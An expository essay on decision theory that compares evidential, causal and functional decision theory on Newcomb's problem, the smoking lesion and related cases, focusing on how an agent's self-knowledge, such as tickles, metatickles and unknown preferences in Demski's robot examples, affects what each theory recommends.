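# What an Agent Knows About Its Own Decision Procedure in Newcomb-like Problems

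## The test cases and the two ways of valuing an act

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that bears on the outcome. Its main theories agree about most ordinary choices but disagree about Newcomb-like problems. In such a problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an inferior act is correlated with a good state of the world that it does not cause. Philosophers have used these problems since 1969 to test theories of rational choice. The stories usually describe the boxes, diseases and predictors in some detail but include little about the agent, such as whether she can feel what she is drawn to, or knows what she wants or what rule she decides by. This matters because an agent who knows enough about herself may already be able to tell whether the good state obtains, and then her act is no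 longer a sign of it.

### Three cases

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and she cares only about the money. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Nothing can now change what is in the boxes, and the agent knows all of this.

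The smoking lesion has a disease where Newcomb's problem has a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put numbers on a version that they trace to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In this imaginary world smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. The agent cannot observe whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. (Tobacco companies once promoted a real hypothesis along these lines, with a gene in place of the lesion, as Wolfgang Schwarz recounts in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The thought experiment takes the hypothesis as true for the sake of argument.)

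The XOR blackmail letter is a more recent case. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay him $1,000 if she received a certain letter. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is free of termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not pay. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or".) The agent has just received the letter, which states this rule. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gave the original version, in which an AI system that trades stocks stands to lose $150 million in a company scandal and the sender wants $100 million.

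### Two formulas

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both rank acts by expected utility. To find an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much she wants it) by a probability and adds up the results. The two theories differ in which probability they use.

Let A be an act and let K be a state, meaning a description of the relevant facts that the act cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem there are two such states, "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty". Let B be the agent's background information, which is everything she knows when she evaluates her acts. P stands for her probabilities, u for her utilities, and the vertical bar means "given". In cases where the act and the state together settle the outcome, the two formulas are:

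EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A & B) × u(A & K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K | B) × u(A & K)

The sum runs over all the states K. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) present the theories in much this way in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. Their formulas have an extra term for facts that the act does influence, but that term is the same in both, so the theories differ only in whether the probability of K is conditioned on the act. An agent who follows EDT treats her own act as evidence about the state and picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had performed. An agent who follows CDT also accepts that her act is evidence, but she gives that evidence no weight in comparing her options because it concerns something she cannot affect.

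Newcomb's problem has these payoffs:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two, and that utility goes up in step with money. EDT then gives:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

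Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So EDT recommends one box by a wide margin, and it would still do so if the predictor were far less accurate. If R is the predictor's accuracy, one box is worth R × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so one box is worth more whenever R is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would still take one.

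CDT values each act using p, the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. Two-boxing is the dominant act, meaning that it does better in every state.

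One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Schwarz's textbook puts the two-boxers' reply in terms of a friend who can see into the opaque box. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. The agent therefore knows what a better-informed adviser would recommend, and following EDT means doing the opposite. Two-boxers add that the one-boxers' wealth doesn't show that taking one box made them rich, just as the wealth of business-class passengers doesn't show that a business-class ticket makes its buyer rich. The dispute has remained unresolved for more than fifty years.

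The smoking lesion has the same structure, with smoking in place of two-boxing and survival in place of the million. If the agent treats smoking as a sure sign of the lesion, EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, while CDT favours smoking by $1,000 however likely the lesion is. Critics of EDT like this case because refraining looks pointless, since the agent gives up a pleasure without changing whether she has the lesion. The theories also disagree about the blackmail letter, where EDT recommends paying and CDT recommends refusing.

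Predictors of this sort matter partly because milder versions turn up in less exotic settings. Schwarz's textbook describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but one prisoner is 80% confident that her partner, who thinks much as she does, will choose as she chooses. Under EDT, her expected sentence is 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 years if she stays silent, so EDT recommends silence. CDT recommends confessing. Neal also argues that Newcomb's problem needs no science fiction if the predictor is only moderately accurate, because people in different categories (philosophy students, say) surely differ in how often they take one box.

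### What the agent knows about herself

B appears in both formulas and covers everything the agent knows. Neal's examples of what it might contain include living in Paris, having a headache, having hated a course in decision theory, and feeling an initial inclination to take one box. Facts like that inclination are as much a part of B as the rules of the game, so EDT and CDT both take self-knowledge as an input without any refinement.

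The agent may therefore apply the 90% figure, which describes people in general, to herself only if nothing else she knows changes how likely she thinks the predictor is to be right, given either act. Neal makes this an explicit requirement for a genuine Newcomb problem and shows how a story can violate it by accident. In a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger, a predictor with a 99% success rate has asked a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates have just been scoffing at someone who took one box. Neal points out that she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her probability that it is full is then close to zero whichever act she considers, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. The predictor is still 99% accurate in general, but she knows which of her traits the predictor used and how people with that trait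 choose.

What happened to her is an example of screening off. Suppose two colleagues take the same bus to work. If one is late, that is evidence that the other will be late too. But once the office hears that the bus has broken down, the first colleague's absence is no further evidence about the second. The breakdown screens off one absence from the other. Similarly, a fact B about the agent screens off her act from a state K if, once she knows B, the act gives her no further evidence about K, so that P(K | A & B) = P(K | B) for every act A open to her. When this holds for every state K, the EDT and CDT formulas are the same, so the theories cannot disagree. Defenders of EDT have relied heavily on this, most famously in the tickle defence, which holds that a felt craving to smoke already provides all the unwelcome evidence that smoking would.

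Self-knowledge can also change what CDT recommends when no act is dominant. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because the $1,000 advantage of two-boxing is the same for every p. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes a case where it does. Death has predicted with perfect accuracy which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. Her life is worth $1,000 to her, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, CDT values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899, so it recommends fleeing. If she is 90% sure that she will flee, CDT values staying at $900 and fleeing at $99, so it recommends staying.

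An agent can know several different things about herself, which the literature does not always distinguish. Her inclinations are what she feels drawn to before thinking the matter through, such as a craving for a cigarette or a hunch in favour of one box. Her preferences are how much she values each outcome. She might not know her preferences exactly, and this matters in the smoking lesion problem, where the lesion works by changing how much people like smoking. An agent who knew exactly how much she liked it would have strong evidence about whether she had the lesion.

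She may also know which act she is leaning toward. This knowledge takes the form of act probabilities, which are the probabilities she assigns, before choosing, to performing each act. They can change as she deliberates. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the resulting feedback loop, an idea he credits to Skyrms. As the agent becomes more confident that she will take one box, she becomes more confident that the million is there. That can change how her acts compare, which gives her new evidence about what she will do.

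An agent may also know which decision theory she follows. If she is certain that she follows CDT, she can conclude before seeing any boxes that she will take both, and she can guess that a competent predictor has left the opaque box empty.

That inference is easy because the problem is easy. In a harder problem, she might know exactly which procedure she follows and still not know its output, the act it will select. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators working on 6,288 + 1,048. The same sum illustrates this point, because a person can know every rule of addition and still not know the answer until she works it out.

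Yudkowsky and Soares build a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), around this output. An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The forecast in Newcomb's problem depends on that output, but the lesion and the termites do not, so she takes one box, smokes, and refuses to pay the blackmailer.

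## When the agent can feel its own inclinations

The tickle defence of EDT relies on the agent noticing her craving for a cigarette before she decides whether to smoke. A "tickle" is any feeling the agent can notice that is a sign of the hidden cause. Huttegger illustrates the idea for Newcomb's problem with an actual tickle in the left little finger, which the agent feels only if the million is in the box. If she knew what the tickle meant, she would learn nothing more about the box from her own choice.

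### Smoking with and without a known craving

Suppose half the population has the lesion. The craving occurs in 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it. Among people with the craving, 80% smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, and 20% of everyone else smokes. The risk of cancer is 50% with the lesion and 5% without it. Smoking is worth +10 to the agent and cancer −100.

Take first an agent who has no idea whether she has the craving. Of people with the lesion, 74% smoke (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and of people without it, 26% do. The two groups are the same size, so 74% of smokers have the lesion and 26% of abstainers do. Her risk of cancer given each act is then:

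If she smokes: 0.74 × 50% + 0.26 × 5% = 38.3%

If she abstains: 0.26 × 50% + 0.74 × 5% = 16.7%

EDT values smoking at 10 − 38.3 = −28.3 and abstaining at −16.7, so it recommends abstaining.

Now suppose she notices a craving. Of people with the craving, 90% have the lesion, whether or not they go on to smoke, because the lesion has no further influence on that choice. Her risk of cancer is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 5% = 45.5% either way. Smoking is worth −35.5 and abstaining −45.5, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT already did.

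If she had introspected and found no craving, her risk would have been 9.5% whether or not she smoked, and EDT would again have recommended smoking. So an EDT agent can work out in advance that she will smoke whatever introspection reveals, yet she abstains if she doesn't introspect. A critic of EDT will find this odd, and it affects how much the defence can establish.

The example assumes that the lesion affects smoking only through the craving. Small departures from this assumption don't change EDT's recommendation. If cravers without the lesion smoked 40% of the time instead of 80%, smoking would be some evidence that a craver has the lesion, but not enough to outweigh the pleasure (−37.6 for smoking against −38.8 for abstaining). If they smoked only 30% of the time, EDT would recommend abstaining again (−37.4 for abstaining against −38.2 for smoking).

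### Eells's metatickle argument

Many hidden causes produce no particular feeling. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued, in *Causality, Utility, and Decision* (1981), and the book *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), that a rational agent doesn't need one, because her own beliefs and desires can do the same work. Her knowledge of them is the metatickle. Huttegger quotes the central premise from the 1982 book, and two other accounts fill in the rest: Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, and Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

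1. The agent's act and the state of the world go together only because they have a common cause.
2. The common cause leads a rational agent to perform the act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act come out best.
3. The common cause does not act through her decision rule, the method by which she gets from beliefs and desires to a choice.
4. The agent accepts premises 1 to 3, and she knows what her beliefs and desires are.
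5. If she ever fails to do what she has chosen, the direction of the slip has nothing to do with the state.
6. Therefore, given what she knows about herself, her act is no further evidence about the state, and EDT and CDT agree.

Khan puts the core of this in symbols. Let C be the common cause, A the act, S the state, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Premises 2 and 3 imply that once T is fixed, the common cause makes no difference to how likely the act is:

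P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so the act also makes no difference to how likely the common cause is. And if the act bears on the state only by way of the common cause, then:

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

The craving in the example corresponds to T. The first equation holds because cravers smoked 80% of the time with or without the lesion. The second holds because their cancer risk was 45.5% whether or not they smoked.

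The last step assumes that the common cause screens off its two effects from each other. In the smoking case, this means that among people with the lesion, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often. Philosophers call this pattern a conjunctive fork. Eells's 1982 defence relied on it, but Eells and Sober offered a version that does not in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986). They held that the remaining assumptions were about rational deliberation, not the nature of causation.

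The same reasoning leads EDT to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Unless the predictor's record is a fluke, its forecasts depend on something about the agent. Eells supposes that this same factor also influences her choice through her beliefs and desires. If she knows her beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast. Suppose that, knowing them, she is 30% confident that the opaque box is full. Her confidence stays at 30% whichever act she considers, so EDT values taking one box at $300,000 and taking both at $301,000.

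Premise 3 needs a defence, and Khan quotes one from Eells, who thought a rational agent would regard any effect of the common cause on her reasoning as too slight to matter, because her training and whatever else makes her rational would overwhelm it. This is plausible for a lesion that makes people like tobacco, but much less plausible for a predictor, who could predict well just by finding out which decision theory the agent follows.

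### Agents who do not know their own minds

David Lewis attacked premise 4 in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). He accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if being fully rational includes knowing one's own beliefs and desires. But he thought decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational, such as someone who can't tell what she wants but still has to decide whether to smoke.

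In the smoking example, the defence requires the agent to be certain that she has the craving. If she is only fairly sure, smoking is some evidence that she has it, and so some evidence of the lesion.

| Her confidence that she has the craving | Cancer risk if she smokes | Cancer risk if she abstains | EDT value of smoking | EDT value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no introspection) | 38.3% | 16.7% | −28.3 | −16.7 |
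| 90% | 44.5% | 34.4% | −34.5 | −34.4 |
| 95% | 45.0% | 39.2% | −35.0 | −39.2 |
| 100% | 45.5% | 45.5% | −35.5 | −45.5 |

With these numbers, an agent who follows EDT switches to smoking once her confidence passes about 90%. So she needs good insight into herself, but not perfect insight. The threshold would rise if cancer were worse or the pleasure smaller.

Eells acknowledged the worry. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes him as saying that a decision theory should ideally apply to less sophisticated agents too. Eells replied that the agent needs only to be aware enough of her beliefs and desires, and according to Armendt's summary, she may gain this awareness by watching her own deliberation. He also argued that CDT needs help from self-knowledge just as EDT does. Armendt discusses a simple version of the example, which Eells published with William Harper. The agent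 has three options, and a reliable predictor has forecast only whether she will choose C.

| | Predicted C | Predicted not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

CDT recommends B if the agent thinks the probability that the predictor forecast C is below 1/3, C if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A if it is higher. But if she expects to choose A, she should think the predictor forecast "not C", which makes B better. If she expects to choose C, she should think the predictor forecast C, which makes A better. Only B still looks best once she expects to choose it. Eells took B to be the right answer and concluded that CDT goes wrong unless the agent attends to her own deliberation.

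Armendt disagrees, holding that an agent whose beliefs favour A should choose A. If she learns something by watching herself deliberate, she should use it, and CDT allows this. It isn't a flaw in the theory that people with different information choose differently.

A defender of EDT could try to use this answer against Lewis too, since the smoker who hasn't noticed her craving also just has less information. But it doesn't fit quite as well there, because she knows that EDT would recommend smoking whatever introspection revealed. She therefore can't say that her abstinence depends on what she might have found.

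Some writers sympathetic to EDT have also doubted the metatickle argument. Huttegger lists Paul Horwich (*Decision Theory in the Light of Newcomb's Problem*, 1985) and Arif Ahmed (*Evidence, Decision and Causality*, 2014) among those who point to its gaps and idealisations. Huttegger thinks the most glaring gap is that Eells never makes clear which beliefs and desires T describes. They could be the ones the agent starts with or the ones she has after deliberating, and if they change in between, something has to govern the change. Skyrms used a model of that change to argue that deliberation need not make the two theories agree.

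Ahmed uses the tickle defence more narrowly. He applies it to realistic medical cases, where he thinks the hidden cause works only through the agent's present beliefs and desires, and she knows enough about these that her act gives her no further evidence of the cause. Addictive drugs, for instance, change behaviour by changing what people want. But he doesn't think the defence covers every case of correlated choice. Two prisoners might resemble each other in how they reason or carry out their decisions, and neither could detect this by examining her desires. He defends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, as Weirich (2015) explains in a review also titled *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Ahmed's position looks easier to defend than Eells's. Eells wanted EDT to agree with CDT in every case, so any case in which a premise fails counts against him, whereas Ahmed needs the premises to hold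 only where abstaining seems absurd.

### Slips between choice and act

Premise 5 still needs a defense even if the agent knows her own beliefs and desires perfectly. Armendt tests it with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's variant of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the two prisoners think alike. With Sobel's numbers, each serves four years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Each prisoner also thinks that she might slip, choosing one act but performing the other, and that if she does, her partner probably will too.

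Suppose the agent knows that she and her partner will both choose to confess, and assume for simplicity that their slips always coincide. If she confesses, neither has slipped and she serves four years. If she ends up silent, both have slipped and she serves one. EDT therefore ranks silence above confession, even though confessing is better for her whatever her partner does. Her beliefs and desires don't cause the slips, so the slips remain correlated even when she knows what she believes and wants.

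Eells and Sober reply that a rational agent should regard the direction of a slip as random with respect to the outcome. If she thought that something would make her act match the outcome however she deliberated, there would be little point in deliberating. They add that, to the extent she does think this, standards of rational choice don't properly apply to the problem, so EDT's mistakes there count little against it. Armendt answers that correlated slips can be quite common without making any act inevitable. He doubts that decision theory's relevance comes in degrees like this, and points out that even if it does, EDT still gives bad advice in problems where decision theory is quite relevant.

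Armendt seems right about the logic, but the example is strained. Sobel, who opposes the tickle defence, asks what could make two prisoners slip together. A stroke might stop one of them from confessing, or a secret dose of a truth drug might make her confess after all, but it's hard to see why she would expect such a thing to happen to her if and only if it happened to her partner. Sobel thinks it is enough that the case is possible.

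### Ideal agents and the popcorn problem

In his main objection, Sobel grants everything Eells says about self-knowledge. He supposes that an ideal agent calculates, notices which way she is leaning, recalculates in light of that, and continues until her act is no longer evidence about anything it doesn't influence. This gives the right answer in Newcomb's problem because two-boxing is dominant, and a dominant act must come out ahead once the evidence is gone. That reasoning doesn't apply to Sobel's Popcorn Problem, which has no dominant act.

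A cinema-goer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal message when, and only when, there is popcorn for sale, and that she would go to the lobby only if the message influenced her. Her going would therefore be a nearly certain sign of popcorn. Sobel describes the outcomes only as very good, bad and so on, but these numbers fit. Finding popcorn is worth 10 and a wasted trip −10. Staying is worth −5 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. She thinks there is a 5% chance of popcorn overall, but a 95% chance if she goes and a 1% chance if she stays.

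EDT values going at 9 and staying at −0.05. CDT, which uses the overall 5% chance of popcorn, values going at −9 and staying at −0.25. If she deliberates in Eells's way, EDT favours going, so she becomes confident that she will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. By the end she thinks popcorn is about 95% likely whichever act she considers. Her act is then no longer evidence about the popcorn, just as Eells said, but EDT still recommends going. Sobel thinks this is plainly the wrong answer, because she had good reason to believe the popcorn was gone and has done nothing since except calculate.

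The subliminal message weakens the example, because she believes that only the message would make her go, yet she is now about to go because of a calculation. If she notices this, she has no reason to treat her going as a sign that there is popcorn. Sobel also mentions a version in which the manager reliably predicts how much popcorn he will sell and stocks accordingly. That version doesn't depend on how she reaches her decision, and is harder for Eells to answer. In *The popcorn problem*, Eells (1989) denied that Sobel's example is a genuine counterexample.

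Sobel developed the attack in two further papers. *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) argued that even ideal followers of EDT and CDT would act differently in some problems without a dominant act, and would hope for different things in some cases where someone else is acting or nobody is. *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* (1991) takes up the same cases. The smoking example suggests how the two followers' hopes could differ. The agent's brother can't feel her craving. If he ranks facts by how good the news would be, he should hope to hear that she abstained, though he knows that abstaining does nothing for her health and deprives her of a pleasure. The difference in hopes matters only if, as Sobel suggests, a good theory of choice should fit with a good theory of what to hope for, so someone who thinks decision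 theory is only about choosing can ignore it.

### A case with nothing to screen off

A more recent paper, *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022), describes the general strategy behind the tickle defence as conditioning on confounders. A confounder is a factor that makes an act and an outcome go together although the act doesn't influence the outcome. The lesion is a confounder, and conditioning on the craving has the same effect as conditioning on the lesion, because the craving lies on the path from the lesion to smoking. Vassend accepts that this lets EDT match CDT's verdict about smoking, but argues that EDT can't reproduce all causal reasoning. His example involves no predictor or common cause.

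Someone who knows nothing about computers has one that works well but occasionally freezes, and there's no repair shop nearby. She reasons that leaving it alone won't change how likely it is to work and that trying to repair it will make it less likely, so she should leave it alone. Vassend proves that EDT can't represent both of these thoughts in the natural way, as comparisons between the probability that the computer works given an act and the probability that it works overall.

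This is because the overall probability is an average over the things she might do. Suppose the computer has a 90% chance of working this week if she leaves it alone and a 50% chance if she tries to repair it, and she has a 25% chance of trying. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, so leaving the computer alone appears to raise its chance of working from 80% to 90%. The two figures match only if she is certain she won't attempt a repair. Vassend doesn't require her to assign probabilities to her own acts, only that her other probabilities be consistent with some such assignment. CDT avoids the problem because it compares each act with how the computer behaves undisturbed. Conditioning on more facts about the agent doesn't help EDT here, since there is no misleading correlation to remove.

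EDT still gives the right advice, because 90% is more than 50%, but Vassend objects to how it reaches that advice. People often have no precise probabilities and decide by this sort of inference, and he thinks a theory of rational choice should capture it. An EDT calculation could use separate probabilities for the computer by itself and for the computer with her at the keyboard, but he argues that the distinction between them is causal. And if EDT's probabilities may be based on causal reasoning without restriction, EDT can match CDT's advice in every case without appealing to tickles.

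This result is weaker than a case where EDT gives bad advice, and it gives the smoker with a known craving no reason not to smoke. A defender of EDT could answer that the 80% was only a forecast that allowed for her own meddling, and that the right comparison is with a computer that nobody touches. The arithmetic supports that answer, but identifying that comparison as the right one already requires some causal reasoning.

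## When the agent does not know its own preferences

David Lewis objected to the tickle defence on the grounds that some people can't tell what they want, but he only sketched such an agent. Abram Demski described one in detail in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017). Demski wanted a consistent version of the smoking lesion problem. He thinks the original is inconsistent because people who follow EDT wouldn't smoke whether or not they had the lesion.

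### The hunted robots

Demski's agents are robots with two parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs about the world. The other uses those beliefs and the robot's utility function (how much it wants each outcome) to calculate the value of each act. The first part has no record of the utility function and no access to the second part's calculations, so the robot's preferences affect its choices even though it doesn't know what they are. In the EDT and CDT formulas, the robot calculates with u, but B contains no facts about u. The robot can't notice a craving, which blocks the tickle defence, and it can learn about its preferences only from what it does.

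Two types of robot exist in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and no other robots. The robots know all this but can't see the list.

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
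| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

EDT needs a probability of destruction given each act, but this probability is undefined for an act that no robot ever performs. Demski therefore has every robot pick an act at random with some small probability, the exploration rate.

Suppose the robots follow EDT and nearly all of them abstain. Abstaining then tells a robot almost nothing about its type, so its risk if it abstains is about 50%, and abstaining is worth −50. Now let smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the others. A fraction k/(k + 1) of all smokers are then smoke-lovers, and a smoke-lover values smoking at:

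10 − 100 × k/(k + 1)

If both types smoked only through exploration, k would be 1, smoking would be worth −40 and abstaining −50, so smoke-lovers would start to smoke. But if all of them smoked, nearly every smoker would be on the hunter's list and nearly every abstainer would be safe. Smoking would then be worth about −90 and abstaining about 0, so smoke-lovers would stop. Both acts are worth −50 when k = 1.5.

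With 10,000 robots and an exploration rate of 1%, for instance, about 75 smoke-lovers smoke and about 50 of the others do. The others value smoking at −61, so they smoke only when exploring. Smoke-lovers therefore make up 60% of smokers, and the extra 10 points of risk exactly cancel the pleasure of smoking. Demski suggests that slight noise in the robots' calculations could keep the smoke-lovers smoking at this rate.

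A commenter on the post worked out the results for other proportions and checked them with a simulation. If a fraction n of the robots are smoke-lovers and n is below 0.9, then k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²). Above 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke much more often, with probability 10 − 9/n, which is about 53% when n is 0.95. Smoking gives little further bad news to a robot that is already almost sure the hunter will come for it.

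CDT gives simpler advice, which is to smoke. Smoking doesn't put a robot on the list, so a smoke-lover assigns the same 50% risk of destruction to both acts. Its expected utility is −40 if it smokes and −50 if it abstains. The hunter destroys it either way, so it ends up with −90, whereas an EDT smoke-lover nearly always ends up with −100. The CDT robots therefore do better here, although one-boxers often point out that they end up richer in Newcomb's problem.

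Demski wanted this case because he thought that the other main argument for CDT over EDT, the blackmail letter, loses its force if an EDT agent chooses a policy before it receives any letter. Choosing early doesn't help the robots, because there is no useful earlier point at which they knew even less. One commenter suggested that each robot might rewrite itself as a CDT robot that could consult its true utility function. Demski answered that the robots who dislike smoking wouldn't want this, because as far as they know they might be smoke-lovers, so the new robot might smoke. They would prefer to write a dislike of smoking into the new robot, but doing that would be evidence of what they prefer.

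### A payoff table that favours EDT

Johannes Treutlein replied in the comments to *Smoking Lesion Steelman* that the same ignorance can make CDT go wrong. In his version, the robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of pleasure but later makes it sick, a loss of 100, unless the hunter destroys it first.

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | +10 | −90 |
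| Smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Other robot abstains | 0 | 0 |

The hunter still destroys every smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover that smokes will certainly get +10. But a CDT smoke-lover thinks it has only a 50% chance of being on the list, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers ever have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover, and the hunter will destroy it and it will get +10.

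EDT's success here depends on what the other smoke-lovers do. If both types smoked only through exploration, half of all smokers would be smoke-lovers, and EDT would also value smoking at −40. Under EDT, smoking has the higher expected value only if smoke-lovers smoke more than nine times as often as the others. Either smoking or abstaining could therefore be stable in a population of EDT robots. Still, EDT allows the better result, while CDT rules it out unless the robot starts out at least 90% sure that it is a smoke-lover.

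Treutlein traced both failures to the way the robots calculate. A smoke-lover calculates probabilities as if it might not be one, but it uses a smoke-lover's utilities throughout. A consistent calculation would also use the other type's utilities for the cases where the robot is of that type. Robots of both types would then get the same answer and act alike, so their acts would reveal nothing and EDT and CDT would agree.

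The calculation is consistent because it stops the robot's actual preferences from affecting its choice, but this means some robots act against those preferences. In Demski's case, with equal numbers of each type, every robot would value smoking at −45.5 and abstaining at −50, so all of them would smoke, including those who dislike it. In Treutlein's case, every robot would value smoking at −45 and abstain, so the smoke-lovers would forgo the +10 they would get from smoking.

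Another commenter defended CDT by retelling Treutlein's case as a story about a magic sword. People in the story can't tell whether they are good or evil. The sword guides a good person to heroic deeds but makes an evil person itch for life. Someone with a good person's values values taking the sword at +10 if she is good and −90 if she is evil, the same payoffs as Treutlein's smoke-lover. If she is good without knowing it and thinks most people are evil, she seems right to leave the sword alone, as CDT recommends. A real person might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding the sword and conclude that she was good, but the robots can't have that kind of evidence.

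The story makes CDT's caution look sensible, but the same defence causes trouble in Demski's original case. Suppose only one robot in twenty is a smoke-lover. On its beliefs alone, a robot should expect smoking to leave it 0.45 worse off on average (0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1). A CDT smoke-lover smokes anyway, because it calculates with its actual +10. CDT gets the better result there by using a preference the robot doesn't know it has, so a defender of CDT can't then say that a robot should be judged only by what it knows.

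Demski tried to combine the strengths of both theories. He proposed that we suppose the robot has performed an act, update its beliefs about its type, and use those beliefs to calculate the act's gain, meaning how much better it is than the alternative. In the original case, smoking has a gain of +10 and abstaining has a gain of −10, so the smoke-lover smokes. But Treutlein used his own table to show that the proposal fails. There, a smoke-lover that abstains thinks it has at most a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, so the gain from abstaining is at least 40, compared with 10 for smoking. Demski conceded the point.

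### When the agent can observe every cause of its choice

In both robot cases, the two theories would agree if the robot knew it was a smoke-lover. In Demski's case, the robot would then know that the hunter was coming, and both theories would value smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100. In Treutlein's case, both would value smoking at +10 and abstaining at 0.

According to *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, CDT and EDT agree when the agent already knows everything that directly influences her act. Demski says he probably took this principle from an academic paper that he could no longer find. In a causal diagram, an arrow runs to the act from each of these direct influences. CDT in effect removes the arrows before considering each act, so it doesn't treat the act as evidence about its causes. EDT leaves them in place. But if the agent already knows all the direct influences, she can't learn anything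 more from her act about them, or about anything connected to the act only through them, so removing the arrows makes no difference. Eells's metatickle argument applies this idea to one set of causes, the agent's beliefs and desires.

On this view, CDT corrects for agents' inability to observe all the causes of their own choices. It removes the connections that full self-knowledge would have screened off. Demski admits that his robots are badly designed, but he doesn't think such ignorance is unrealistic in AI systems or in people who are unsure of their own values. Still, the argument for CDT would be stronger if some causes had to stay hidden even from a well-designed agent.

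One commenter proposed the example of an agent deciding whether to attempt a mission. Success is worth 100, failure −1,000, and not trying 0. The agent thinks it has a 50% chance of success, but it could run a calculation that would reduce its payoff by 10 and change the probability to either 1% or 99%. Running the calculation first is worth 34.5 on average, and trying without it is worth −450. The commenter claimed that EDT would sometimes recommend trying without it, because an agent that saw itself trying would infer that it must have run the calculation and got 99%. Demski replied that EDT uses everything the agent knows, including that it hasn't run the calculation. The commenter later decided that the example rested on a confusion. Something can influence the choice without misleading an EDT agent, provided the agent knows about it.

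Hardware faults are harder to rule out. A cosmic ray can change the result of a calculation, and no machine can detect every such fault before it acts. But Demski doesn't think this helps CDT. A machine that notices it is about to do something bizarre has good reason to suspect a fault and shut down. Because the fault is a cause of the act, a machine that follows CDT may ignore this evidence. The better protection is to run the calculation several times on separate hardware.

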